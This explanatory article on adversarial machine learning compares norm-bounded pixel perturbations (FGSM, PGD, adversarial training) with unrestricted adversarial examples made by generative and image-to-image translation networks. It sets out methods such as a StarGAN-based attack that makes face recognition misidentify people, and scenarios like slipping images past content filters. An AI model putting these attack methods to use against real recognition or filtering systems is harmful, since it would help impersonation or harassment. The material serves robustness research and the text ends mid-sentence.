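# Unrestricted adversarial examples made by image-to-image translation, and how they differ from norm-bounded perturbations

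## What are norm-bounded perturbations and image-to-image translation?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. With images, an attacker usually starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixels, by amounts a person would hardly notice, to make the model label it differently. The change is a norm-bounded perturbation if its size, measured by an Lp norm, does not exceed a fixed limit. Most published attacks and defences assume such a limit.

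Image-to-image translation is a technique from computer graphics in which a neural network changes one property of a picture, such as turning brown hair blond or a summer landscape into a winter one. Many pixels change by large amounts, but people still recognise the face or the place. An attacker who steers such a network towards a classifier's mistakes can produce an unrestricted adversarial example, which is any legitimate image that the classifier labels differently from a human judge, however far it is from known images.

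Mistakes of this kind matter outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and high-security systems that mistook people wearing glasses for someone else.

### Classifiers and their mistakes

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. A greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white); a colour picture needs three numbers per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how a neural network produces the label. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people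 read as probabilities, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat".

Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss here is about 0.41; if the probability of "cat" dropped to 0.1, the loss would rise to 2.3. An attacker can use the same loss but hold the weights fixed and change the pixels to raise it.

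Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a label they had chosen. In one test, they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attack is called targeted when the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, as here, and untargeted when any wrong label will do.

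### Measuring the size of a change

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value, the Lp norm of the whole change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The three most common versions in the literature are L2, L-infinity and L0. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any single pixel value. L0 counts how many pixels changed and, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out, is not a true norm. Doubling every change leaves the count the same, whereas a norm would double.

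Take a greyscale image of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose an attacker raises the second pixel to 0.8 and lowers the third to 0.1. Two pixels have changed, so L0 is 2. L2 is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5. The largest single change is 0.4, and that is L-infinity. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 instead gives quite different numbers:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
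|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +0.3, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overall brightening is the larger change under L0 but the smaller one under L2 and L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner declined to judge which of these best matches human perception, remarking only that no such metric matches it perfectly.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. A typical L-infinity budget for small colour photographs is 8/255. Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets every value change by up to eight levels, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

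Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the ability of such small changes to alter a label to the large number of pixels in an image. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the output by more than 1,500 times the average magnitude of the weights. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

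### Searching inside the budget

The attacker's problem is now easy to write down. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a model with weights $\theta$, find the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible without going over budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the gradient of the loss to determine whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

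Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it runs as follows for an L-infinity budget:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
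3. Project: return any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Then go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The "descent" in projected gradient descent refers to the negative of the loss. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) uses ten rounds, a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Ten steps in one direction would change a pixel value by 20 levels, but projection limits the change to eight.

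PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD, though they did not rule out rare, higher peaks.

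### Training against attacks, and proving that none exists

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs the attack finds. Against the strongest attacks tested, the best MNIST model trained this way had an accuracy above 89%, while the model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had an accuracy of 46%.

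Such figures show only that the attacks somebody ran did not succeed. A certificate is stronger because it is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a given size, called the certified radius, changes the model's output for a given input. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) computes a region that contains every final-layer output a norm-bounded perturbation could produce. If the predicted class is the same everywhere in that region, no perturbation within the norm bound can change it. Other methods, such as randomised smoothing, produce certificates in different ways.

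### What the bound buys

Whether a model has made a mistake depends on the right answer. Somebody has already supplied that answer for a photograph from a labelled dataset, but strictly speaking, nobody has supplied one for a new image that an attacker has made.

The bound lets researchers skip human labelling. If the change is small enough, they can assume that a picture of a cat still shows a cat and keep the old label. Szegedy and colleagues relied on this assumption when they wrote that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Adversarial training relies on it too, because it creates new images throughout training and each one needs a label. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) gave up the bound in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples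 with Generative Models*, so they had to pay people to look at the images.

How large a perturbation can be without changing an image's label depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues could defend a budget of 0.25 on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can easily read the altered digits. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, we can no longer assume that any image keeps its label, because an attacker could set every pixel to 0.5 and produce a plain grey square. Copying the original label therefore relies on a judgement about human vision, which someone makes once when choosing $\epsilon$ instead of repeating it for each image.

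A fixed budget also makes claims about defences testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks that every defence come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, because without one no experiment could properly contradict the defence's claims. "May change no pixel by more than 8/255" is a very precise limit on what the attacker may do. The paper acknowledges that the norm-bounded threat model is very limited and matches real threats poorly, but defends its use because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. It adds that withstanding small perturbations does not show much about robustness to other attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for comparing defences, also treats norm-bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient.

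In some fields, a limit on the size of the perturbation was never the natural constraint. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the attacker needs a program that gets past the detector and still does its harmful work, no matter how many bytes have changed. Changing the hair in an image of a face is similar, provided that the person remains recognisable, and image-to-image translation networks are good at making such changes.

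### Generators, discriminators and paired training

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) popularised the idea of a single method for changing a chosen property of an image while preserving the rest. Its system, pix2pix, learned to turn outlines into photographs, maps into aerial views and daytime scenes into night scenes.

The hard part of training the network is defining a good output. If training penalises only the pixel distance between the output and the correct picture, then where several outputs are plausible, the network learns to produce their average, which is blurry. Isola and colleagues needed a loss that penalised blur, and they took it from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues had introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

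A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real dataset and not from the generator. Training alternates between them on a shared objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones, and makes the generator's images harder to distinguish from real ones. "Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. The word "adversarial" here refers to this contest between the networks. A GAN's images are adversarial examples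 only if someone makes them to fool a model.

The pix2pix generator takes a picture as input and learns from pairs, such as an outline and its matching photograph. The discriminator sees both the input and the output, so an output that looks real but does not fit its input still scores badly. Isola and colleagues added an L1 term to the generator's loss, the sum of absolute pixel differences between the output and the correct picture, with a weight of 100.

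They then tested the method with different parts removed. The generator made street scenes from maps that marked each region as road, car or building, and a separate recognition network labelled every pixel of the results. With the L1 term alone, 42% of these labels matched the original map. Without the L1 term, and with a discriminator that could not see the input, 22% matched, and the generator produced almost the same street for every input. With the full combination, 66% matched, compared with 80% for real photographs.

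### Translation without pairs

Paired training images are often unavailable. For example, there is no photograph of a particular horse as a zebra in the same pose and field. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method that learns from two unmatched sets of images, such as one of horses and one of zebras.

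A discriminator alone is not enough for this. It can check that outputs look like zebras, but a generator that answered each horse with some unrelated zebra would satisfy it completely. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two generators together, $G$ from horses to zebras and $F$ from zebras back to horses, and required that a round trip return the starting picture. The cycle-consistency loss measures how far it misses:

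$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big].$$

If $G$ threw away the horse's pose, $F$ would have no way to restore it, so the loss rewards translations that keep such information.

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image at a time, so translating among $k$ kinds would require $k(k-1)$ generators, or twelve for four hair colours. In *StarGAN*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017) replaced these with a single generator. It takes an image $x$ and a domain label $c$, which specifies a property the output should have, such as blond hair. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, and picked target labels at random during training.

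StarGAN's training combines three losses. The adversarial loss is the familiar contest over realism:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D_{src}(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c}[\log(1 - D_{src}(G(x,c)))].$$

It prevents outputs that do not look like photographs. (In their experiments Choi and colleagues used a more stable variant, the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, for the same purpose.)

Realism alone would let the generator hand back the input untouched. The domain classification loss rules that out. The discriminator has a second output, $D_{cls}$, which learns from real photographs to recognise each property, and the generator pays a penalty when its image does not show the property requested:

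$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}[-\log D_{cls}(c \mid G(x,c))].$$

A generator could still satisfy both by returning a convincing picture of some other blond person. The reconstruction loss guards against this. It borrows the round trip from CycleGAN, using the same generator twice, the second time with the original label $c'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{x,c,c'}\big[\|x - G(G(x,c),c')\|_1\big].$$

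The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{cls} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$. It can produce only one image for a given face and label. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the successor StarGAN v2 replaced the label with style codes so that the same request can produce many different images.

The L1 term in pix2pix compares the output with the correct picture, and those in CycleGAN and StarGAN compare the original with a version that has been translated and then translated back. Unlike the attacker's budget, these terms don't limit the distance between the input and the translated image. If making hair blond requires a third of the pixels to change from nearly black to nearly white, the losses don't penalize the size of that change.

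### What the attacker knows about the target

In *Adversarial Image Translation*, Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) turned StarGAN into an attack on face recognition. They kept its three losses and added a fourth that trains the generator to make the recognition model mistake the translated face for a chosen other person. Like PGD, this training requires gradients from the recognition model, which an attacker cannot always get.

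An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target model's weights, and black-box otherwise. Some black-box attackers can send the model images and read its probabilities, while others see only the final label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "graybox" for partial knowledge and "no-box" for attackers who cannot access the model at all. Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting, because the strongest attacks give the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues also justify this choice with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

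A black-box attacker can also build adversarial examples against a different model and hope they transfer, meaning that they work on the target too. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six small networks trained on MNIST. Examples made for one network caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, depending on the pair. Random noise stronger than most of those perturbations caused error rates of 0% to 18%.

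Kakizaki and Yoshida found a similar gap between the settings with their translated faces. With white-box access, their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target model gives the intended wrong output, was about 90%. When they made the faces against one recognition network and tested them on another, about 30% of the attacks also worked on the second network.

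## What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, and who decides the true label?

Without a perturbation budget, researchers need another way to decide which images an attacker may submit and what their true labels are. Song and colleagues defined two sets of images, one for norm-bounded attacks and a wider one with no limit on distance.

### Two sets of images

Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all digital images under consideration. The classifier $f$ gives one of $K$ labels to any image in $\mathcal{I}$, even to pure static. The true label comes from an oracle $o$, in practice one or more human judges. People cannot sensibly label static, so the oracle covers only a subset $\mathcal{O}$, which Song and colleagues call the set of legitimate images. Finally, $\mathcal{T}$ is a collection of legitimate images whose labels are already known, usually a test set. The perturbation-based adversarial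 examples are then

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x-x'\| \le \epsilon \,\wedge\, f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words, $x$ is a legitimate image that lies within $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$. The classifier labels $x'$ correctly, $x$ has the same true label as $x'$, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The definition of the unrestricted set is much shorter:

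$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

An image belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ if it is legitimate and the classifier mislabels it. Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ meets both conditions, because the chain of equalities in the first definition ends with $o(x) \ne f(x)$, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. $\mathcal{A}_u$ also contains images outside $\mathcal{A}_p$. For example, a new photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ even if no test image is close to it.

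Norm-bounded attacks cover a tiny part of the space of images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, considered greyscale images of 229 by 229 pixels and a budget of 16 levels out of 255. They estimated that fewer than one in $10^{4000}$ of all such images falls within the budget of any test image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Nearly all the other images are static, though, so the estimate doesn't measure how much larger $\mathcal{A}_u$ is than $\mathcal{A}_p$.

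### Ordinary mistakes count too

The definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ covers any clear test photograph that the classifier mislabels, whether or not anyone designed it to fool the classifier.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Against a classifier with a 5% error rate, that takes about twenty images on average. All the defences they surveyed were open to this attack, and many made it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues also collected pictures that Twitter users had posted after fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that checks whether a picture contains a hot dog. Some showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users presumably had no special knowledge of machine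 learning.

A generative network mainly gives an attacker a way to find errors on demand. Waiting for a random mistake is little use to someone who needs one particular face to pass as one particular employee. Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much the number of errors matters. In his view, security depends more on whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one point near each image, a tiny share of the images around it, but for most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. By this standard, Kakizaki and Yoshida's network, which usually fooled its white-box target, is a more serious problem than a classifier that fails on one ordinary photograph in twenty.

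### Searching for errors from scratch

Song and colleagues found their errors with an auxiliary classifier GAN. Its generator $g(z,y)$ takes a latent code $z$ and a class $y$, such as the digit 3, and produces an image of that class. A second classifier $c$, trained alongside the generator, learns to recognise the classes. After training, Song and colleagues kept the generator fixed and searched for a latent code whose image people would place in a source class $y_s$ but the target model would place in another class $y_t$. The search minimises

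$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\} - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s)).$$

The first term falls as the target model's confidence in the wrong label rises. The second keeps the code close to a random starting code $z^0$: each of its $m$ numbers can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and larger moves are penalised. Without this term, the search might keep arriving at the same image. The third favours images that $c$ still classifies as the source class. It is a rough substitute for the oracle, since a person can't label an image at every step of the search. The substitute helps only if $c$ and the target model tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesised they do.

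They explained the attack's success by applying Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's linear argument to the numbers in the latent code instead of to pixels.

In a second version of the attack, the search also adds a little pixel noise to the generated image, up to a fixed maximum size. Norm-bounded attacks are a special case of this version. If the generator is a lookup table that returns stored test images, the search cannot move to a different image, and the third term is dropped, then the attack searches only for pixel noise, much like PGD.

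Song and colleagues took the true label of each new image to be the majority vote of five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers could also choose "N/A" if a picture did not look legitimate or fitted no class. To check the procedure, the researchers tested it on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels. By the workers' labels, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time against adversarially trained classifiers, and it also got past certified defences.

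Song's generator receives only a class and some random numbers, so the women's faces it produces don't depict anyone in particular. A translation network starts from a photograph of a particular woman, and the result should still show her. Human judges therefore check that an image made from scratch shows the class the generator was supposed to produce, while for a translated image they check that the original photograph's label still applies after the edit.

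An attacker's target determines whether they can create a new input or have to alter an existing one. Song and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a newly manufactured one, perhaps smaller or in a different font. This attacker can use any sign that drivers recognise. But somebody who wants a filter to miss a specific photograph has to start from that photograph.

### A contest with human judges

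Brown and colleagues proposed a public contest to test defences under the wider definition. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and weights and look for a bird that it labels "bicycle", or the reverse. Attackers could obtain the image by any means. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest taking photographs, rendering 3D scenes, combining images in an editor or using a generative model.

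A single confident mistake would break a defence, but the classifier could abstain on any attacker's image. To rule out classifiers that always abstain, the organisers required each one to answer without a mistake on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

At least three people would judge each attack. A picture would count only if all of them said it definitely showed either a bird or a bicycle and definitely did not show the other. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden, and be either real or a photorealistic rendering. A defender who still found the picture ambiguous could appeal to a review board. Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders.

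The voting rule can substantially change the measured attack success rate, even with the same pictures and classifier. Suppose each judge independently has an 80% chance of seeing a bird in a picture. A majority of five judges will call it a bird 94% of the time, but three judges will all agree on "bird" only 51% of the time.

The full contest seems never to have opened. The organisers planned to start it once somebody had beaten a warm-up round of three fixed attacks: a norm-bounded attack in L-infinity, another in L2, and a search over rotations and shifts. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three. An undefended network had scored 1.6% and 4% on the two norm-bounded attacks. According to a notice in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers were checking the entry and preparing to launch the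 full contest. In the copy held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the notice is dated April 2020. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025.

The perfect score doesn't measure how well the model would have done against people free to submit any bird image. Brown and colleagues had warned that defenders could tailor a model to the fixed attacks. To show how easy this was, they wrote a few lines of code that added random noise to the input and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. This stopped both norm-based attacks without solving the underlying problem.

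### What the attacker is free to do

An attacker in the contest could submit any clear image of a bird. Real attackers usually have more specific requirements, which Gilmer and colleagues sorted into five "action spaces". In two of them, the attacker starts with an image they did not choose.

| Action space | Starting image | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
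| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The original content is still there | Pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a real input | Banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition |

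Most translation attacks are content-preserving. The attacker has a photograph of a person or a street, and the result must still show that person or street. In one of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, for example, somebody wants to harass a victim by posting compromising pictures on a social network that filters them automatically. It doesn't matter if viewers notice that the hair is a strange colour, as long as they recognise the victim. Song's images made from scratch are better described as content-constrained, since any image of a 3 or of a woman's face will do.

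The same translated image can belong in a different row if the audience changes. Suppose an attacker sends an edited face to an online identity check whose staff have never seen the original photograph. The face only has to look real to them, however much it differs from the original. Gilmer and colleagues say a key question about any threat is whether the perceptual distance between the starting image and the submitted image matters for security.

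This question is the basis of their critique of norm-bounded research. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that used the standard rules, with a random starting image and a small Lp budget. The action space closest to these rules is the indistinguishable perturbation, and they couldn't find a convincing real-world example of it. In the scenarios the papers mentioned, the attacker usually had a simpler option. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no machine learning and works against every classifier. Someone trying to get past both a camera and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with glasses that fool only the camera.

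The same objection applies to some translation attacks. A door camera takes its own picture, so an attacker cannot give it an edited file. The threat is more plausible where people upload images themselves, as on social networks.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the norm bound. They point out that changing an image of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed some limit and used the Lp norm as a proxy for visual similarity. They argue that progress has been harder to measure in language model research because it mostly has no such bound. Even so, they consider the norm-bounded problem itself largely unsolved.

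Gilmer and colleagues accepted that clear, quantifiable rules encourage research, but objected that the solutions did not carry over to other attacks. They took the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations and altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked. The model's robustness to this attack was 0%. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using the model's weights or training data. The median number of tries before the model made a mistake was six.

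### Cases on the boundary

Researchers have not used the term "unrestricted" consistently. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, proposed a narrower definition for images that somebody has made by altering an original $x$ into a new image $x'$. The original must have exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and the method of alteration must not be one defined by an Lp limit on pixels. Three conditions then apply. The label that most people give must be the same for $x$ and $x'$, the classifier must give $x'$ a different label, and $x'$ must not look edited. For the last condition, people rate how modified an image looks, written $R_H$, and the average ratings of altered and original images may differ by at most a tolerance $\Delta$:

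$$|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta.$$

Ordinary test errors no longer count as unrestricted adversarial examples, because the classifier must first label the original image correctly. Song's images don't count either, because they weren't made from an original image. A face translated to have blond hair can still qualify, even if anyone could tell it apart from the dark-haired original, because raters judge only whether the picture looks edited, and natural blond hair doesn't.

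A translated face may drift so far that people are unsure who it is. This doesn't matter if the classifier sorts faces by gender, as in Song's experiments, but it does if the label is a person's name, because a face recognition system has made no mistake when it fails to recognise somebody whom people can't recognise either. Judges who don't know the person will need to see the original next to the translated face and decide whether the two match. If 55% of people say they do, the most common answer is "same person" and Fazlija and colleagues' first condition holds, but three judges who had to be unanimous would all give that answer only about one time in six.

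Ambiguous images are another problem, because the oracle has to return a single label. Brown and Olsson give the example of a bird riding a bicycle, which their contest would have excluded. Fazlija and colleagues also exclude ambiguous originals, since an attacker could otherwise move a classifier from one correct label to another and count that as a success. Song and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using digits and gender, which they considered less ambiguous for their workers than the CIFAR-10 classes.

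A rotated photograph of a bird still shows a bird, but its pixel distance from the original usually far exceeds any normal perturbation budget. It can therefore be an unrestricted adversarial example even though no generative network made it. In the warm-up round, one undefended network labelled 98.8% of clean pictures correctly, but only 49.5% after the search over rotations and shifts. Rotation can also change the true label: a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that labels it "9" is right.

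Drivers can see stickers on a stop sign and still recognize the sign. If a classifier labels the image as something else, the image belongs to Song's unrestricted set. Under Brown and colleagues' rules, nothing may hide the bird in a picture, so a sticker covering part of the bird would disqualify the picture, but a sticker on the wall behind it would be allowed. Under Fazlija and colleagues' definition, much would depend on whether the sticker looked like part of the scene or like something pasted into the file afterwards.

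### The limits on an unrestricted attack

Attacks without a pixel norm still have other limits. An attacker who relies on a generator can use only the images it can produce, called its range. Song and colleagues describe an ideal generator as one whose range is exactly the set of legitimate images. Real generators miss many of those and produce some images that people reject. Song's second attack added pixel noise to extend the range slightly. StarGAN is much more limited because it produces only one output for each face and label. Some recent attacks also place an Lp budget on the latent code. Fazlija and colleagues still count them as unrestricted because the pixels can change by any amount.

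The judges also set limits on what counts. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which around a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers. In the earlier rounds, a formula multiplied the attack success rate by scores for naturalness and perceptual closeness to the original. The organisers included closeness to stop teams from submitting difficult pictures they had found online, which would have been much like a test set attack. In the final round, five people voted on whether each successful image kept the original's meaning, and five people graded its quality.

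The winning team used a norm-bounded attack. It tried L-infinity budgets from 4 to 64 levels, starting small, and stopped once a separate group of networks gave the true class a probability below 1%. This approximated the smallest change that would fool the hidden target model. The rules did not require small changes, but visible damage lowered a team's score. The second-place team had the lowest attack success rate of the top five in both earlier rounds, and Chen and colleagues attribute its final place to the good visual quality of its images.

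## Why can a large pixel change leave the meaning of an image intact?

A norm measures changes in pixel values without regard to what the pixels depict. People judge an image by the objects in it, and most objects stay what they are when their colour, lighting or position changes. Pixel values can therefore change a lot without changing what the image shows, though even a small change can be enough to make it show something else.

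### Large distance, same meaning

Take a colour photograph of a woman's face, 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose her hair fills a fifth of the picture and a translation network lightens it by 0.4 in every channel. About 30,106 values change, so

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = 0.4, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{30{,}106 \times 0.4^2} \approx 69.$$

The L-infinity distance is about 13 times the common budget of 8/255. Changing every value in the picture by the full 8/255 would produce an L2 distance of only about 12. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used images of the same size and put the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. The blond version's L2 distance from the original is more than half that, yet people who know the woman would normally still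 recognise her.

Whether the true label survives depends on what the classifier is for. Changing the hair colour in a photo of a face doesn't alter the label if the classifier identifies people, but it does if the classifier sorts faces by hair colour. Recolouring a lemon green may also change its label, to lime. The norm of an edit is the same whatever the classifier is for, so we can't use it to determine which changes matter.

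A small shift is even harder to notice than a new hair colour. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to people but, for most images, a large one in any Lp metric. Suppose the 224-pixel image contains a sharp vertical edge from top to bottom, with a dark wall at 0.1 on one side and bright sky at 0.9 on the other. A one-pixel sideways shift switches a column of 224 pixels from one value to the other, giving an L-infinity distance of 0.8 and an L2 distance of about 21. If the image shows a fence with ten such edges, the L2 distance is about 66, nearly as much as for the new hair colour.

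*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two real examples, images of a dog and a horse that were shifted and rotated slightly to fool a network. People can still recognize both animals, even though at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each 32-by-32-pixel image changed, and at least one value moved by 0.87 or more.

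*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) concludes that people probably do not judge changes to an image by the L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. If so, the problem is not merely that researchers have set the threshold too low. Participants started from an original image and increased one kind of change at a time until they could just see it. If people used a particular norm, all these barely visible changes would have the same size in that norm, but the sizes did not match for L1, L2 or L-infinity. L0 failed because it does not measure how much each pixel changed, while people notice a change only once it is strong enough.

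### Small distance, different meaning

A small pixel change can also alter an image's meaning, which is a bigger problem for norm-bounded research because researchers keep the original label on the assumption that small changes are harmless. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The L2 distance was 19. Random noise of the same L2 size, spread over the whole photograph, was imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise and notice the pineapple, but both changes fit within the same L2 budget. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

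An image is an invariance-based adversarial example if it lies within $\epsilon$ of an original that the model labels correctly, has a different true label, and still gets the old label from the model. An ordinary norm-bounded attack instead changes the model's label while the true label stays the same. Song's set $\mathcal{A}_p$ leaves out invariance-based examples because it requires the true label to stay the same, but the wider set $\mathcal{A}_u$ includes them.

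The size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true label is

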